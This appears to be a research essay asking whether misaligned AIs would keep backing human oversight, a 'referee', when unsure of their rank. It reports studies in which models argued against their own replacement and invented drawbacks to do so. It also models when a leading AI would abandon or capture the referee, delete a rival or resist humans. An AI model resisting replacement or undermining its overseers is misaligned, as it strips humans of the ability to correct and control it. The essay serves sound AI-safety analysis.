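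In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were about nine times as high among people who did not know their field. In the second and third studies, which had many more participants, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect was no longer clear in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B".

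After the harvest, once everyone had seen their field and what the assistant did for them, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited from that in a poor field, now had a rich one. In the second study, 66% of the people in this position who had first chosen without knowing their field kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest and then moved to a poor field, only 29% and 33% kept that principle.

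About a third of the people who chose protection for the weak behind the veil gave it up when it stopped protecting them. That is far fewer than pure self-interest predicts, but the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle. The veil's effect may also be smaller than the gap between 66% and 30% suggests. Many people in the informed group had picked the principle because they knew they had a poor field, so the people most likely to switch were concentrated in that group.

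Weidinger and colleagues think that fairness explains why people stuck to their principle. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for about 6.5%. In the second, people who mentioned fairness had nearly five times the odds of keeping their principle when it went against their own interest.

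In the fourth study, participants were told that the rest of their group were computer programs, which makes it the most relevant to AIs that don't care about one another. People behind the veil still chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew their field. But when their position changed, those who had chosen behind the veil were not clearly more likely than the others to stick to their choice. The study had only 253 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, its result is what one would expect if people insured themselves without feeling they owed the others anything.

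### Choosing who to share with

Economists have run similar experiments with money. In *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance* (Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt, 2013), 170 people played in groups of about ten for 32 rounds. Each round, everyone received 10 tokens to invest and a random productivity, which multiplied their investment by 1.2, 3 or 5. Before investing, each person joined one of three communities. Members of the first kept whatever they earned, members of the second split the total equally, and members of the third split it in proportion to what each had invested.

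Some participants knew their productivity when they chose a community. Others had a clue that narrowed it to two equally likely values, and the rest knew nothing about it. Everyone learned their productivity before investing, but nobody could change community until the next round, when they drew a new productivity.

| What participants knew when choosing | Share who chose to keep their own earnings |
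|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| Low or middle productivity | 16% |
| Low or high productivity | 43% |
| Middle or high productivity | 84% |
| Low productivity | 22% |
| Middle productivity | 87% |
| High productivity | 97% |

Almost everyone who knew they were at the top refused to share. Productivities changed every round, so the last three rows largely describe the same people, who shared only when they were unproductive.

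The clues help show how fast support fades. Among people who learned only that their productivity was middle or high, and so equally likely to be 3 or 5, 84% kept their own earnings. When people knew their exact productivity, the average for those two groups was about 92%. Vague good news therefore had most of the effect of certainty. Similarly, a square-root AI can give up on the referee while it still sees a one-in-three chance of losing.

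Gerber and colleagues also tested Buchanan and Tullock's prediction that people who know less about their future will agree more, and found that it did not hold. Communities with different rules existed side by side at every level of information, and even people who knew nothing about their productivity did not all choose the same rule. Gerber and colleagues attribute this to people expecting their next productivity to resemble their current one, although each draw was independent. An AI that made the same mistake would treat a temporary lead as lasting and abandon the referee too early.

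Bjerk (2016, *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*) let people choose any level of redistribution from none to a completely equal split. Participants were paid a random rate for each correct answer to questions on subjects such as mathematics and sport. Some proposed a level before earning anything and could not revise it after learning their earnings. They mostly wanted a modest amount of redistribution. More than 85% proposed some, and fewer than 10% proposed an equal split.

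Other participants already knew their own and everyone else's earnings when they made a proposal. About 70% of them proposed one of the two extremes. Most people in the upper half proposed no redistribution, and most in the lower half proposed an equal split. The remaining 30% had mainly earned close to the average, so being generous cost them little. The experiment compares two separate groups, so it doesn't show how any one person's proposal would change after they learned their earnings. But it does suggest that people who were unsure of their place wanted sharing mostly as insurance.

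When participants who knew their earnings could exchange anonymous messages before proposing, substantially more of those in the upper half proposed a high level of redistribution than when they could not. Bjerk also looked at American survey data and argues that the experiment may help explain how views on redistribution change with age, as people become more certain of where they will end up.

### Keeping an agreement

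In *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi studied whether people break a rule they have agreed to, which is different from changing their minds about it. Participants agreed on a principle for dividing a sum of money before they knew their roles. Once they learned their roles, some could earn more by ignoring the principle. They met only once, so they had no future dealings to protect.

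People tended to comply with an agreement if they had taken part in it and expected the others to comply too. Newcomers to a group complied less, even if they came from another group that had agreed on the same principle. *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice*, a later summary of this line of research, reports that compliance was significantly higher when the people deciding whether to comply had made the agreement themselves.

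This is discouraging for an agreement between AIs, because companies keep replacing them. If AIs behaved like these participants, a new model would feel less bound by its predecessor's bargain, even if it would have accepted the same terms itself. Humans would then need each generation to agree for itself, and some generations would already know their rank.

Voigt (2015), in *Veilonomics*, surveyed theoretical, experimental and historical work on veils and concluded that the central conjectures about them were unsatisfactory in theory and refuted by the evidence. "Refuted" seems too strong for the experiment he ran with Gerber and Nicklisch, in which people did choose more redistribution when they knew nothing than when they knew everything. But support did not rise steadily with uncertainty and end in agreement, as predicted. The evidence that people at the top stop wanting to share is much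 stronger than the evidence that uncertainty makes everyone want the same rule. This combination is close to the worst for a referee among AIs, because they might not agree on one while uncertain, and the strongest might stop supporting it once they learned their place.

### Courts as insurance for politicians

Independent courts are the nearest real equivalent to a referee among rivals. A governing party makes the laws and commands the police, so it could often defy or dismantle a court that ruled against it. The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer argued in 1994 that politicians leave courts independent when they expect elections to continue but don't expect to keep winning them. The Liberal Democratic Party governed Japan from 1955 to 1993, and in Ramseyer's account it controlled judges through their postings and promotions. In the United States, where two parties regularly replace each other,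 federal judges have more freedom.

Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) applied this idea to the creation of constitutional courts in Asia, and described them as insurance for parties that might lose elections. In South Korea, evenly matched political forces negotiated the 1987 constitution, which created a strong court. In Mongolia, the former communists expected to keep winning, and the constitution let parliament reject the court's initial rulings.

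In Matthew Stephenson's 2003 model, risk-averse parties use a court to restrain one another. The court's rulings have to be moderate, because a party will not tolerate a court that harms it more than the protection from its rivals is worth. Stephenson compared countries and found that the data fitted his prediction that political competition supports judicial independence.

Later research found exceptions. In *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012), Maria Popova compared Russian and Ukrainian courts in the early 2000s. Ukraine had the more competitive elections, but its courts were less independent. She argued that a government in danger of losing has the most to gain from judges who will help it win.

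The same temptation exists in the two-AI model. Suppose an AI could capture the referee and get all 80 of the AIs' units for itself. A square-root AI with even odds of being the stronger values the honest referee at √40, or 6.32, and the captured one at √80, or 8.94. Even if failure left it with nothing, it would attempt the capture whenever it put its chance of success above about 71%. Uncertainty about rank gives an AI a reason to want a referee, but the referee will stay honest only if it is hard to corrupt.

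### Hungary after 2010

Hungary's Constitutional Court began as the kind of bargain the insurance theory describes. The ruling communists and the opposition agreed on it in 1989, before the first free elections, and it opened in January 1990. Voters then replaced the government in 1994, 1998 and 2002, so every large party had reason to expect to be in opposition at some point.

In April 2010, Fidesz and its small ally won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament, which let them amend the constitution without anyone else's votes. In July they ended the requirement for opposition support in nominating the court's judges. On 26 October, the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on certain severance payments. On 16 November, parliament passed a revised version of the tax and removed most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget.

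That came three weeks after the ruling and less than seven months after the election. The following year, parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. A new constitution came into force in January 2012, along with a lower retirement age that forced many ordinary judges out. In March 2013, a further amendment stripped the court's rulings under the old constitution of their legal force.

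The turnover models leave out a leader that uses its first period in power to make the next change of leader less likely. Fidesz could not know in 2010 that it would win Hungary's next election, but it could improve its chances. It rewrote the electoral law in 2011 and won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

From 1994 to 1998, an earlier Hungarian coalition of Socialists and Free Democrats also held more than two thirds of the seats. It left the court's powers alone, even after the court struck down important parts of its austerity programme in 1995. Neither party could amend the constitution by itself, and the coalition lost the next election. A secure majority therefore allows a government to weaken a referee quickly, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Among AIs, the equivalent of this coalition would be a group of leading systems that still needed one another's help to remove human controls.

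### Whether constitutions come from a veil at all

Buchanan thought that uncertainty about the future affects how people choose real constitutions. The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees. In Econlib's *Magna Carta Club*, he accepts that this uncertainty may shape some constitutional rules but claims that most of them permanently lock in existing advantages. He mentions evidence from the United States Constitution but does not explain it there. He had never read Magna Carta, so he proposed testing the two theories by reading it with his audience and seeing which better predicted its contents.

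The records of the American convention of 1787 contain evidence for both sides. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, reports that George Mason urged wealthy delegates to look after the poor because, within some years, their own descendants would be among the lowest classes. This is almost exactly Buchanan's argument. But Vermeule adds that delegates from large and small states often pursued their short-term interests anyway and had to settle the main questions partly by open bargaining.

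The size of the group may matter too. *Expressive and Instrumental Voting*, a paper on constitutional economics, argues that a veil encourages people to vote to express their values, without much regard for the consequences. If a small group writes the constitution, the veil disappears and its members set themselves up as an oligarchy. A handful of leading AIs, each with good information about the others, would be more like the small group.

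If Caplan is right that constitution-makers usually lock in their own advantage, humans could do the same while they have the upper hand, without waiting for AIs to agree. But his theory also predicts that an AI that gained the upper hand would rewrite the rules in its own favour, and it gives no reason to expect that humans could live with the new rules.

### Rules that keep positions uncertain

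Vermeule, a legal scholar, asks how a constitution can keep decision-makers uncertain after it takes effect. He calls the devices that do this *veil rules*. One example is the blind trust. An official who regulates the stock market hands her investments to someone who doesn't tell her what they are, so she doesn't know which decisions would make her richer.

One kind of veil rule requires laws to apply only to future conduct, because legislators who can punish past acts know exactly whom they will hurt. Another kind requires laws to be general, so that legislators might fall under them too. Vermeule shows that neither is enough alone by imagining a statute that imposes death on anyone named Vermeule who steals from now on. The statute applies only to future conduct, but everybody knows its target. A rule for AIs above some level of computing power would have the same defect if only one system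 exceeded that level. To keep the AIs uncertain, humans would have to write the rule before anyone knew which system would exceed the level first.

Brennan and Buchanan also relied heavily on making rules last a long time. Vermeule doubts that this works well. People who care much less about the distant future than the present will choose whatever benefits them now, however uncertain their later prospects are. They may also expect their successors to undo the rule or interpret it away, in which case they gain nothing from moderation today. In *Bush v. Gore*, which decided the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to the case before it and so avoided being bound by that reasoning later.

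Delay deals with the first of these problems. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution says that a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election to the House. Members can still vote for a pay rise, but some of them will not be there to receive it. A delay means that a decision applies only in a later period, when people are less able to predict their interests.

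Delaying the referee's start could have a large effect on AIs whose lead changes hands. Suppose the stronger of two AIs has an 80% chance each year of staying ahead, and an AI that has fallen behind can recover. The current leader then has an 80% chance of being ahead after one year, 68% after two and 61% after three. A square-root AI that is 80% confident of being ahead would reject a referee that started next year. It would accept one that started in three years, because 61% is below its break-even confidence of two thirds. If the leader had a 90% chance of staying ahead each year, the delay would have to be five years.

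This assumes that the AIs do not fight in the meantime. Members of Congress cannot cancel the next election, but an AI that faced no referee for three years could use that time to delete its rival. Delay is therefore a better way to strengthen a working referee than to create a new one. For example, humans might announce that stricter inspections will begin in three years and keep the existing controls in place until then.

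Veil rules also have drawbacks. Vermeule points out that they deprive decision-makers of useful information and make them less active by removing self-interest as a motive. He thinks this helps explain why the American constitution imposes more of these rules on Congress than on the president, whom the framers wanted to act energetically. Human regulators of AI would face a similar tradeoff. If they could make only general rules that took effect years later, they would seem impartial to every AI, but they could not respond to a dangerous system that appeared this month.

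### From people to AIs

The participants who kept protecting the weak after their own position improved tended to talk about fairness. A misaligned AI might not care about fairness, so the 66% who stayed loyal in the tree-harvesting study are a poor guide to what it would do. The people in the redistribution experiments who knew they were at the top are probably a better guide, and most of them stopped sharing.

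In the harvesting and redistribution experiments, participants also had no way to break the rules. Someone with a productivity of 5 who had joined the wrong community could not take back his earnings by force, and no participant could overpower the experimenter. Individual people, whether in a laboratory or a parliament, are also roughly similar in strength. Even Fidesz depended on millions of voters and on officials who carried out its laws. An AI far ahead of its rivals might need less cooperation, and so have fewer people to persuade before it could act against the referee.

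The stakes were also lower in these experiments. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and participants in the experiment by Gerber and colleagues took home about €14.50 on average. An AI that might be deleted has far more to lose, so it should want insurance more while its rank is uncertain. But it may also gain more by getting rid of the referee once it is ahead.

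## How uncertain rank is for today's AI systems, and what models choose when given a place

The case for a referee depends on AIs being unable to tell which of them will be strongest. Today's AI systems partly meet this condition, because the leader has changed often. But how uncertain an AI should be depends on whether it measures success by its own position or its company's. Single models fall behind within weeks, while a company can lose the lead and regain it.

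### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and the end of June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

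This count is by model, so it includes each time a company overtook itself, as OpenAI did when it followed GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro. A later Epoch AI table, with data from 1 September 2026, also names the developers. Its release dates give almost the same median for models, 48 days, but the lead passed from one company to another only nine times.

| Developer | Times it took the lead from another company | Days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 1 September 2026 | Share of the period |
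|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 668 | 73% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 4% |

Google DeepMind's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. OpenAI lost the lead five times in this period, including when GPT-4 lost it, and had regained it four times by September 2026.

The ranking of larger groups of models has been more stable than the ranking of single companies. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. In another comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A Chinese or open-weight AI could therefore be fairly confident of staying behind, which gives it a strong reason to want protection. But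 a Chinese AI might doubt that a system run mainly by Americans would protect it from an American AI.

### Knowing who is ahead

The index cannot always settle which model leads. In Epoch's figures from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. In the September figures, Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch recalculates the index when it adds benchmarks and models, which can shift older scores slightly.

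Both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so each interval covers more than five months of progress. If the errors in the two scores were independent and normally distributed, the chance that Claude Fable 5 was the more capable model would be only about 61%. That is below the two-thirds confidence at which a square-root AI would abandon the referee, but above the 44% at which a linear AI would.

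Even a perfectly measured index would leave much of an AI's rank unknown, because rank here means power to get its way. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A model that was mediocre at most things but excellent at breaking into computers might beat the top-scoring model in a conflict. Access to chips and money would also matter, and benchmark scores don't include either.

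The strongest model may also be one that its developer has not released. Epoch's summer table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but gives it no index score. An AI that wanted to know its rank would have to guess at rival companies' unreleased models. It would also have to look up its own test results, since its training mostly ended before anyone could test the finished model.

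Poor measurement makes it easier for AIs to agree on a referee as long as it leaves each of them unsure of its rank. It can have the opposite effect if two AIs each pick the tests they do best on and both conclude that they would win. Keeping test results vague would therefore not be enough to preserve the uncertainty. Humans who wanted to preserve it might publish results with accurate margins of error, so that a narrow lead looked as uncertain as it was.

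### A model that can only fall behind

Companies usually release a model with fixed weights. It may gain better tools, but it does not keep learning while rival companies train new models. A model in first place can therefore be almost certain that it will be overtaken, and unsure only of when, unlike the two AIs at the start, which had even odds of being ahead later.

This changes the earlier model of AIs that contest 100 units every year, in which an AI that lost the lead could win it back. Suppose instead that it never can, and let q again be the leader's persistence and d the discount factor. Without a referee, a square-root AI gets √90 in every year that it stays ahead and nothing after that, which is worth √90 / (1 − dq). With a referee, it gets √40 every year, worth √40 / (1 − d). It keeps the referee if:

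√40 / (1 − d) ≥ √90 / (1 − dq)

Since √40 is two thirds of √90, this simplifies to q ≤ (3d − 1) / 2d. For the linear AI, replacing the square roots with 40 and 90 gives q ≤ (9d − 5) / 4d.

| Discount factor d | Highest persistence at which a square-root AI keeps the referee, if the lead can return | The same, if the lead never returns | Linear AI, if the lead never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 67% | 17% |
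| 0.8 | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 97% | 93% |

The linear AI never kept the referee when the lead could return, but now it has a reason to keep it. Without a referee, it would get nothing for the rest of its future once it fell behind.

No model in Epoch's count led for a full year, which suggests that q, the yearly persistence, is near zero. If q is zero, a square-root AI keeps the referee when d is at least one third, and a linear AI keeps it when d is at least five ninths. So a leading model could be certain about its rank and still want a referee, because it knows it will soon be weak.

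As before, this holds only if old models keep their 40 units. A model that expected its company to switch it off, or thought a rebellion could stop companies from training its replacement, would have as much reason to act quickly as to protect the weak.

### Caring about successors

An AI might also care about what later models do. The share-price AI can reach its goal through any successor that keeps its maker's shares rising, even after its own weights are deleted. Its uncertainty is then about how its maker's future models will rank. An AI that only wanted to keep itself running would not care which model led after it was gone.

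For an AI that counts its maker's later models as its own side, the records of companies matter more than those of individual models. If the future resembled the 30 months in the table, OpenAI's models would lead 73% of the time. That is above the break-even confidence of two thirds, so a square-root AI that identified with them would oppose the referee. One that identified with Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's models would support it. Nine changes of lead are too few to predict the next ten with much confidence, but an AI would have to start from some estimate, and 73% is far from even odds.

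A misaligned AI can't assume that its successors will share its goal. Its developer may discover the goal and train the next model not to have it. The old AI would then gain nothing if the developer regained the lead, and might see the successor as another rival. It could be more confident that a successor shared its goal if the developer had lightly retrained the old AI instead of training a new model from scratch.

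### Humans partly set the ranks

Developers decide which models to train, how much computing power to use and when to release the result, so the humans who are supposed to act as referee also help decide which AI becomes strongest. In the two-AI model, rank was a matter of luck that neither humans nor AIs could influence.

This can make an AI more loyal. A square-root AI that was 80% sure of being the stronger would normally oppose the referee. But if its developer would find out and give more chips to its rival, lowering its chance of being the stronger to 60%, the AI would do better to keep supporting the referee. Its support would come from fear of losing its place, so it would end once humans could no longer take chips away from it.

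An AI that depends on humans for its rank also has a reason to please them. It might follow the rules, report on its rivals and speak well of human oversight to get more computing power. Humans could easily mistake this for a desire for insurance. Each AI would also have a reason to influence any decision about whether to replace it, including when humans ask for its advice on that decision.

### Asking a model whether to replace it

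Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues asked 23 models for this kind of advice in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company compares the AI system it uses with a possible replacement. Each scenario gives both systems' scores on three to five benchmarks, and the replacement always scores higher on average, by up to five percentage points.

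Every model judged every scenario twice, once when told that it was the system in use and might be shut down, and once when told that it was the proposed replacement. The scores were the same in both versions, so a model that based its advice only on them should have given the same advice both times. That advice could reasonably have been to keep the old system, if the model thought the improvement too small to justify switching. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old one and installing the new system when it was the new one. They call this share the *self-preservation rate*.

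The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering had the highest, at 77.7%. More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.1 reversed its advice in 20% of scenarios, but the newer GPT-5.2 did so in 61%.

A model that answered by flipping a coin would have a rate of 25%, so the lower figures are hard to interpret by themselves. But such a model would also argue against its own role in both versions of about 25% of scenarios. Migliarini and colleagues give a full breakdown for six models, and five of them did this in no more than 1% of scenarios. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did it in about 24%.

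Models often defended the old system by citing drawbacks of switching that the prompt had not mentioned. In one example, a model acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then planned to bring up stability and the cost of integration. Models in the role of the replacement dismissed the same drawbacks. Reversals were most common when the scores differed by less than two points and became rarer as the gap grew.

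The researchers also asked models to compare the two systems without playing either one. When the gap was small, these neutral judges often kept the old system, but they switched to the new one at a smaller gap than models playing the old system did. The models that reversed most gave advice that mostly matched their neutral advice when they played the replacement, but not when they played the old system. This suggests that resistance to being replaced caused more of the reversals than eagerness to be installed.

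The bias persisted in a version of the test where the old system was more likely to write malicious or vulnerable code. Of the six models tested this way, five reversed their advice in more than a third of scenarios, and the sixth in 31%.

### Reasoning, successors and rivals

Models reversed less often when they reasoned more before answering. The reversal rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 70% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 86% with reasoning off to 42% with it on.

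The researchers then added single sentences to the prompts for two versions of the larger Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons before it answers.

| Added to the prompt | Reversals without reasoning | Reversals with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
| A competitor will also answer, and the company will compare the answers | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
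| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48% | 27% |
| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

Calling the new model a fine-tuned version of the old one (the same model after further training) lowered the rate in both cases. This is some evidence that models treat a close successor partly as a continuation of themselves. If so, what a model thinks will happen to its maker's later models could affect how it feels about a referee. The figures with reasoning are less certain because that model's rate had a standard deviation of 15 points across repeated runs.

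Models also favoured their own maker's products when the prompt used their real names and published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although that model also had the stronger results. GPT-5.1 likewise preferred GPT-5.2 to other companies' models and accepted it in 68% of trials. An AI with this preference would be more like the one that identifies with its maker's line of models than like one that cares only about its own survival.

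Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including some with lower reported scores, in 51% to 100% of trials. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that its low self-preservation rate may come from excessive deference instead of good judgement. This matters for a referee because a model that always defers would accept human rules while humans were in charge, but it might also give way to a stronger AI that told it to stop obeying those rules.

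### Advocacy or self-preservation

A reversal doesn't prove that a model wants to survive, and the researchers treat their rate as a measure of choices, making no claim about motives. When a prompt assigns a model a role and asks for a recommendation, the model may simply argue for that role, as a lawyer argues for whichever side hires her. The neutral comparison is some evidence against this explanation, because a model that only argued for its assigned side should have been about as biased in one role as in the other.

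Some models may also have recognised the test. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated cut its reversals from 33% to 20%, but had little effect on the non-reasoning version. The researchers tried to suppress two models' internal signs of recognising a test, which should have increased the measured bias if the models had been hiding any. The bias did not change noticeably in one model and fell in the other. The researchers could not run this check on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reversed in about 13% of scenarios and mentioned its own conflict of interest in 43% of its outputs.

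The benchmark is about replacement, and none of its scenarios offers protection from a stronger AI. Its models always knew which system they were or had no stake in the outcome. To test the veil of uncertainty, researchers would tell a model that it was one of the two systems, but not which one, and ask what rule the company should use for replacements. They would then reveal its role and ask again. The difference between the two answers would measure how much the model's support for a rule depended on not knowing its role. In the existing results, models that know their place favour whatever suits them there, much as people at the top did in the redistribution experiments.

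### Voting on who has to go

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets AI agents choose their own rules, including rules that could remove one of them. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. They can propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal and shows the agents what the law would do. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically and stays in force.

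In the easiest version, the lake can supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 the agents need. Over 12 rounds, no agent starved in 75% of runs where groups could make laws, compared with 52.5% where they could not. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the hardest version, the supply falls to 28 units, enough for only four agents. Law-making rarely helped there, and only 2.5% of runs ended without starvation.

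The agents proposed laws that could have saved them. Laws to remove a member who was named in a preview made up 17% of all proposals, but voters passed under 2% of these. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for removal laws it had proposed 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3% of the time when the preview named Qwen itself.

Rehm then took one removal law from these runs and varied what voters could see. When the law took effect at once and the preview named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would come only in a later crisis and the preview showed no victim, 55% were in favour. Two thirds of voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so they had not simply overlooked what the law would do.

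The effect of self-interest followed the same pattern. When the removal was immediate and the victim was named, agents were about 11 percentage points less likely to approve if they were the victim than if another agent was. This gap disappeared when the removal was delayed and the victim was not named. When Rehm delayed the removal but told voters who the victim would be, the gap returned, at 37 points, and overall approval fell to 33%.

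This is fairly close to the constitutional argument. If the fishery can support four agents but not five, a rule that will remove one of them in a crisis gives each a four-in-five chance of staying, which may be much better than a collapse. Agents often agreed to the rule when they did not know whom it would remove, but once they knew, the victims mostly refused. A referee for AIs faces the same difficulty, because the strongest AI has to give something up after learning its rank.

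However, timing seems to have mattered more than uncertainty about the victim. In a follow-up, Rehm had the preview describe an immediate removal as the removal of one agent, without naming it. Approval was 15%, compared with 9% when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal was both later and unnamed, so uncertainty alone had a small effect. An AI like these models might support a referee because its restrictions were still in the future, then resist when they were about to begin.

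Each group of agents appears to have run on a single model, so its members were about equally capable and had no ranks to be uncertain about. The software enforced every law, so no agent could defy a vote by being stronger. A closer test would put models of different ability in one group and let the most capable one break a law at some loss to itself.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. In the hardest version, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time when the prompt contained no extra note. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Because the models' choices depended so heavily on the goals the prompt suggested, these results are weak evidence of what a misaligned AI with firm goals would do. Rehm also cites findings that models sometimes protect one another from shutdown, which would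 give AIs less reason to fear their rivals and more reason to resist humans.

Giving the agents more to share worked better than persuading them. When a common treasury began with 100 units, the agents almost stopped proposing removals, and all five survived in 10 of 40 runs of the hardest version. In the two-AI model, the stronger AI is also easier to keep in the agreement when humans leave more for the AIs to divide.

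### Constitutions without a judge

The agents in *Can AI agents make law?* drafted whole constitutions for an imagined community of AIs. The study ran 40 sessions with models from six families. One model played all the characters in each session, including an idealist, a libertarian and a pragmatist. The characters had different opinions but the same abilities, so again none had to consider being less capable than the others.

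The drafts often protect weak agents, through measures such as safeguards for vulnerable agents and a guaranteed minimum of computing power. Of the 627 clauses, 86 concern terminating an agent, and 38 of the 40 constitutions include at least one such clause. These protections look like the insurance that the constitutional argument predicts, but some of them came from the instructions, which mentioned subjects such as arbitrary termination and the protection of vulnerable agents.

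The drafts contain much less about who would enforce these protections. Only 18 of the 86 clauses on ending an agent specify who may do it. Another 27 call for due process or a judicial process without naming anyone to run it. An AI that feared deletion would get little help from such a clause if its strongest rival could decide what counted as due process.

Humans appear in only 13 of the 40 constitutions. The scenario described them as visitors to a virtual world that AIs owned, and the instructions did not ask for rules about them, so their absence from the rest is weak evidence that AIs would prefer to do without a human referee. It does suggest that models asked to design their own order will not necessarily think of humans as the obvious enforcers, so humans who wanted that role would have to write it into the task.

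Half of the sessions included a character called the Hegemon, assigned to oppose the others and seek control. In one model family it voted against 94% of provisions, while in two others it voted for everything. It had no detectable effect on the constitutions because the others could always outvote it, whereas a dominant AI would not have to accept the result of the vote.

The drafts are also inconsistent about whether one agent may get ahead of the others. One clause forbids concentrating processing power in a single entity for universal control. Another lets each agent use only 2% of its daily computing power to copy itself, and requires wider approval for anything beyond routine maintenance. The AI in the opening example, which wants endless copies, would dislike that rule as much as a human one. But of 49 clauses on agents modifying themselves, 41 make it a right and none bans it. An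 agent that used this right to improve faster than the others could become too strong for the rest of the constitution to restrain.

### How much risk a model would accept

The two-AI model depends most on how an AI trades a guaranteed share against a chance of getting more, and none of these experiments measures that. The fishery votes come closest, but voters could not easily tell how likely the group was to collapse without the law, so a vote could reflect a guess about those odds as much as an attitude to risk.

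Researchers could offer a model a choice between 40 units for certain and a chance of getting 90, then raise that chance until the model took the gamble. The chance at which it switches is its break-even confidence, which ranged from 44% for the linear AI to about 98% for the AI with modest wants. Researchers would need to repeat the test with different wordings, since a single sentence moved Rehm's voters from one extreme to the other. They would also need to check whether the model made the same choices when it had something real to gain, such as computing time for a task it was trying to finish.

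They should also measure patience. Rehm compares the agents' late response to scarcity with earlier research in which agents used up a shared reserve as if they were impatient. If leading models are similarly impatient, turnover in rank will give them little reason to keep supporting a referee, even if they dislike risk. Measuring patience would matter more for models trained to be more cautious, because such training also increased impatience in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*.
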